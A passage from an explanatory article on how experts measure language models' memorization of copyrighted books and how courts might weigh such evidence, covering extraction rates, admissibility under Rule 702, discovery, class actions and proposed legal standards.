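| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
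| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The choice of measurement hardly matters for *Sandman Slim*, but it makes a large difference for *Harry Potter* in the older Llama model. Rowling's lawyers could say that the model contains a third of the book, while Meta's could say that it contains less than a twentieth.

Jurors could easily misread these thresholds. An extraction probability of 0.1 percent is strong evidence that the model memorized the passage, but a juror might take it to mean there is only a 0.1 percent chance that it did. Similarly, an author in a civil case has to prove her facts more likely than not, which doesn't require the model to produce her text more than half the time.

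A low probability also matters more when many people use the model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a million users who each enter the same memorized prefix. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of receiving the exact suffix, about 1,000 of them would receive it. But few people type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot, so an expert would need conversation logs to estimate how many users are likely to do so.

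A threshold of 0.1 percent is too strict for some purposes. Using the much lower thresholds of *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. When they counted only passages whose probability was at least 100,000 times the threshold, the figures fell to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent, so the findings don't depend mainly on borderline passages.

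However, most of this text would never reach a user. With up to 100,000 queries per passage, one could extract only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or at least 18.7 percent with small differences. A judge who wants to know what the model retained could use the 68.5 percent figure, but one who follows Lemley and Cooper's prediction and calls a model a copy only if extraction is straightforward would want a figure based on far fewer queries.

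### Does reconstruction prove copying?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, a February 2026 position paper by computer scientists and legal scholars in Israel, denies that successful extraction shows that a model is a copy. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A PDF of a novel counts as a copy because people can reproduce the novel from it exactly with standard software.
2. Holding the information isn't enough. An encrypted PDF holds as much information as an ordinary one, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy.
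3. Extraction attacks are less like a PDF reader than like an effort to reconstruct a deleted file. They are unreliable, and the people who run them contribute effort and prior knowledge of the text.
4. A successful attack therefore shows that someone could make a copy with the model's help, but not that the model already is one.
5. Courts should therefore judge the outputs.

The paper also discusses mathematical results suggesting that a model sometimes has to retain information about individual examples to learn. Some show only that the model retains some information, which might be facts or other material that copyright doesn't protect. In others, an attacker can recover nearly all the data, but only if they know in advance what kind of data to expect.

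The encryption argument is persuasive for a passage that nobody can extract from a model, but much less so for Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, because the "key" was a few opening characters, some chapter headings and about 100 lines of ordinary code. If a copy is something from which people can readily retrieve the work, the model seems to qualify as a copy of this book.

The objection about prior knowledge is stronger against coverage, because the tester supplies part of the book. But the negative controls rule out the prompts as the source of the matches, so the objection mainly casts doubt on whether an ordinary reader could obtain the book this way.

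The paper's other main argument is about who does the copying. American courts usually hold someone directly liable only for a deliberate act of copying. In the *Cablevision* case, about a remote video recorder, the court held that subscribers made the recordings, because they chose the programs and the system automatically carried out their commands. A person who works hard to extract a novel from a model might likewise be responsible for the resulting copy. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues partly agree. They think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce infringing text than if a plaintiff's lawyer has to run thousands of prompts.

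This argument is reasonable for outputs, but it doesn't establish whether the weights are a copy. The developer chose the training data and ran the training, so any copy in the weights results from the developer's own actions.

The position paper accepts that a model can contain copies. It cites the nearest-neighbor algorithm, which has to store the training data itself because it makes predictions by looking up similar examples. For other models, the paper calls for a formal definition of a neutral attack, one that adds no knowledge of its own, as a PDF reader adds nothing to a PDF. An expert could approximate a neutral attack by writing one program, fixing its settings in advance, and giving it only the opening line of each book. The *Harry Potter* extraction was not quite this neutral, because the researchers picked a book they knew the model had memorized and tried a handful of settings.

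A court that judges outputs still needs memorization tests. The paper recommends checking whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the work. To answer the last question, an expert needs something like a negative control. The paper is right that memorization alone doesn't prove infringement, but it gives too little weight to cases in which a model easily reproduces a whole book.

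### Would a judge admit the tests?

An expert can testify to a jury in a US federal court only if the judge finds that the testimony meets Federal Rule of Evidence 702. According to *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments*, the testimony must be "the product of reliable principles and methods", and the expert must have applied them reliably to the facts. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

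Judges also use considerations from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The law firm RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* lists five: testing, peer review, the potential error rate, standards for using the method, and acceptance among scientists.

Extraction probability does well on most of these criteria. Researchers have tested it on text that models can't have memorized, a peer-reviewed conference published the method, and the field widely accepts the 50-token minimum. The standards controlling its use are weaker, because experts still choose their own prompts, sampling settings and controls.

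The error rate is harder to establish. The official note on the 2023 amendment, quoted on the website Team Evidence, says that judges should receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the note also suggests that experts may not claim a "zero rate of error". The note is about forensic evidence, such as a claim that the features of two items correspond, but matching a model's output to a book is a similar comparison.

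The lowest false-positive rate an expert can choose in a conformal test on randomly drawn passages depends on the number of control passages. With 99 controls, the minimum is 1 percent, and with the 5,000 that Cooper and colleagues used for Wikipedia, it is about 0.02 percent.

The method can't give an error rate for a single book, because the threshold comes from just one newer book. An expert could truthfully say that nothing in the newer book scored as high as the plaintiff's passages, but not that the method is wrong 1 percent of the time. Testing several newer books would show the judge more clearly how much the highest score varies from book to book.

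The method also doesn't estimate how often it misses memorized text, so a defendant's expert who found none would overstate the result by concluding that the model doesn't contain the book.

Testimony also has to fit the case, as Bibas (2023) explained in *Memorandum Opinion* when he considered six motions to exclude experts in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. He postponed until trial his ruling on the experts who would discuss substantial similarity. Lack of fit is a good reason to exclude coverage figures that a party offers as proof of lost sales, even if the expert calculated them correctly.

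Parties are already asking judges to exclude experts on memorization. Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026) reports that defendants in a San Francisco suit over Mosaic's language models argued that a witness wasn't an expert because he had asked ChatGPT whether a model memorized works and repeated its answers. In August, Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reported that a proposed class of authors, probably in the same case, defended an expert who had used a language model to judge test results.

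If the defendants' description is accurate, the ChatGPT answers are very weak evidence, because ChatGPT can't inspect another model's weights by answering a prompt. Using a language model to sort thousands of outputs is easier to defend, provided the expert measures how often the model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues used an AI tool to help find old quotations in their control books, but a person checked every step.

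### A sample protocol for one book

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether an open-weight model has memorized her book. Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by its model, its sampling method, its rule for choosing prompts, its scoring, and its rule for deciding when a score is high enough. The expert should fix all of these before seeing any results. A reasonable protocol would be:

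1. Record the edition of the book. Mark copyright notices, page numbers and quotations from other writers, so that they don't count as the novelist's expression.
2. Record the exact model version, and keep a copy of the weights. Use the base model, which continues text, instead of the chatbot version.
3. Test the whole book with a sliding window and 50-token prompts, as in the books study, then repeat the test with prompts of 200 and 800 tokens.
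4. Calculate extraction probabilities for sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, without otherwise adjusting the model's probabilities.
5. Require a match of 50 tokens. Report exact matches separately from matches with up to five edits.
6. Run the same test on a novel published after the model's training, preferably by the same author. Search the web for the source of any high-scoring passage in it.
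7. Give the model only the book's opening line and let it write continuously, to see whether the text comes out in order.
8. Report coverage at several thresholds, the longest continuous match, the location of every match, the highest scores in the control book, and the cost, including failed runs.

The expert should hand over the code as well as a description of it, because small details can change the result. Cooper examined the code for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the disputed fine-tuning study, and found that it split "don't" into two words, so a five-word match could contain fewer than five ordinary words. The code also instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which the paper didn't mention. That makes it more likely that some short matches came from the prompt.

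The main test takes little computing time. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of GPU time, an average of about three hours each, though the largest models take longer. Testing long prompts and near-matches would add to the computing time.

### Testing a closed model

Without token probabilities, the same test becomes very expensive. To find passages that the model reproduces with a probability of 0.1 percent, an expert would need about 3,000 tries for each of the 2,000 passages in a 100,000-token novel, or 6 million requests in total. The company might also block the requests or filter the answers.

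The developer can run the full protocol on its own model, but an author has little reason to trust settings her opponent chose. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, could solve this. A judge could let the author's expert test the model on the developer's computers under a confidentiality order, or appoint a neutral expert.

The expert should ask for both the base model, to test what the weights contain, and the finished product with its filters, to test what users could receive. The judge may also need to order the company to keep any older versions that the suit concerns.

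Defendants need discovery too. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the *New York Times* to hand over the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit of copied articles, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request is reasonable because nobody can tell from a successful output alone how much of the article was in the prompt or how many other attempts failed.

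Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the news publishers asked the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contained substantial and systematic regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Such a finding might be a fair penalty if OpenAI failed to preserve the logs, but it would not establish how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

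### Class actions and remedies

In a class action, a few authors sue on behalf of many others whose claims raise common questions. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorization claims are poorly suited to class actions because memorization varies so much from book to book. They say courts generally refuse to certify a class when some members can prove copying and others can't.

At three hours per book, a group of authors would need around 70 years of GPU time to test one model on the nearly 200,000 books in Books3. A large developer with 1,000 spare GPUs could finish in less than a month, so a judge might not accept the computing time as a complete excuse for not testing every book. But the tests wouldn't remove that variation, which is the main obstacle to certifying a class.

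Authors could propose a narrower class, such as everyone whose book has coverage above 50 percent, but nobody would know who belonged to it until the tests were finished. They have a better argument for suing together over the copies made for training, because a developer usually processes all the books in a dataset in much the same way.

The number of memorized works also affects damages. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, which an owner can claim without proving a financial loss. Nine in-copyright books in the study had coverage above 50 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. If all nine qualified and Meta had no defense, the maximum would be $1.35 million. The study covered only 200 books, so this figure is not an estimate of Meta's total liability.

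Tests can also show whether a remedy has worked. If a judge orders a company to filter its chatbot, an expert should test the finished product before and after the change. If the order is to remove a book from the model, the expert has to test the model without its filters. Cooper and colleagues add that lawmakers may be less willing to protect developers who deliberately duplicated particular books, so training records could also matter.

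### Proposals for formal standards

Some researchers want courts to examine how developers train models, not only what the models output. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data".

Under this proposal, an author would first have to show unauthorized copying. The developer would then have to show that its training choices didn't contribute substantially to memorization. Once the developer had disclosed its methods and an initial analysis, the author would have to identify a particular problem. If the developer disclosed nothing, the judge could assume that the missing information would have hurt its case.

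Wei, Wang and their coauthors studied the language model Pythia, whose training data repeated some sources, including Wikipedia, up to three times. The data's creators had randomly held back other documents for testing, and the researchers compared these with up to 1,000 training documents from each source. The differences were small, so they concluded that this modest repetition had little effect on how well Pythia 6.9B memorized a document.

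Random selection makes this good evidence about the average document, but a few heavily memorized books might barely change the average. The paper also fits a line to only 22 data points to estimate what would have happened if the developers had left out a whole source. It predicts a noticeable change for a few sources, such as a collection of legal texts, and little change for most others. This estimate is much weaker evidence because the sources differ in many other ways.

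Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate protected expression from facts. They leave judges to decide how much memorization is too much, which could produce inconsistent rulings. Outside technical guidelines might make the rule clearer, but large companies could influence them in their own favor. Wei and colleagues also recommend that developers randomly hold back some of the data they plan to emphasize, so that others can measure the effect later. This would be useful under any legal rule.

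Near access-freeness is a more mathematical proposal. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak compare a model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work. In the strictest version, every possible output must satisfy

P(output from the model) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(output from the safe model)

for the same prompt, where a smaller k means stronger protection. If k is 10 and the safe model would write a passage once in a trillion tries, the real model could write it at most about once in a billion.

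Critics of this approach, including four of the five people who later wrote the February 2026 position paper, argue that privacy-style guarantees don't match copyright law. For example, copyright lets people reuse a novel's ideas and sometimes quote its words, so a strict limit on the novel's influence could rule out lawful outputs. The comparison is also less reliable if the safe model has memorized parts of the novel from quotations on websites.

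Uri Hacohen, Niva Elkin-Koren and others propose using generative models to measure originality. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, a model trained on an enormous collection contains some information about which expressions are common, so it could help a court separate generic elements from distinctive ones. For instance, the idea of a plumber in a video game is generic, but Super Mario is distinctive.

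Such a score might help discount a match like "two cups on the table". But because the approach treats strong memorization as a sign that text is generic, it could also wrongly discount sentences from a famous book. Models memorize Rowling's sentences partly because many websites repeat them, and the paper says that popularity doesn't remove copyright protection. An expert would have to show that a phrase is common because writers arrive at it independently, not because they are quoting her.
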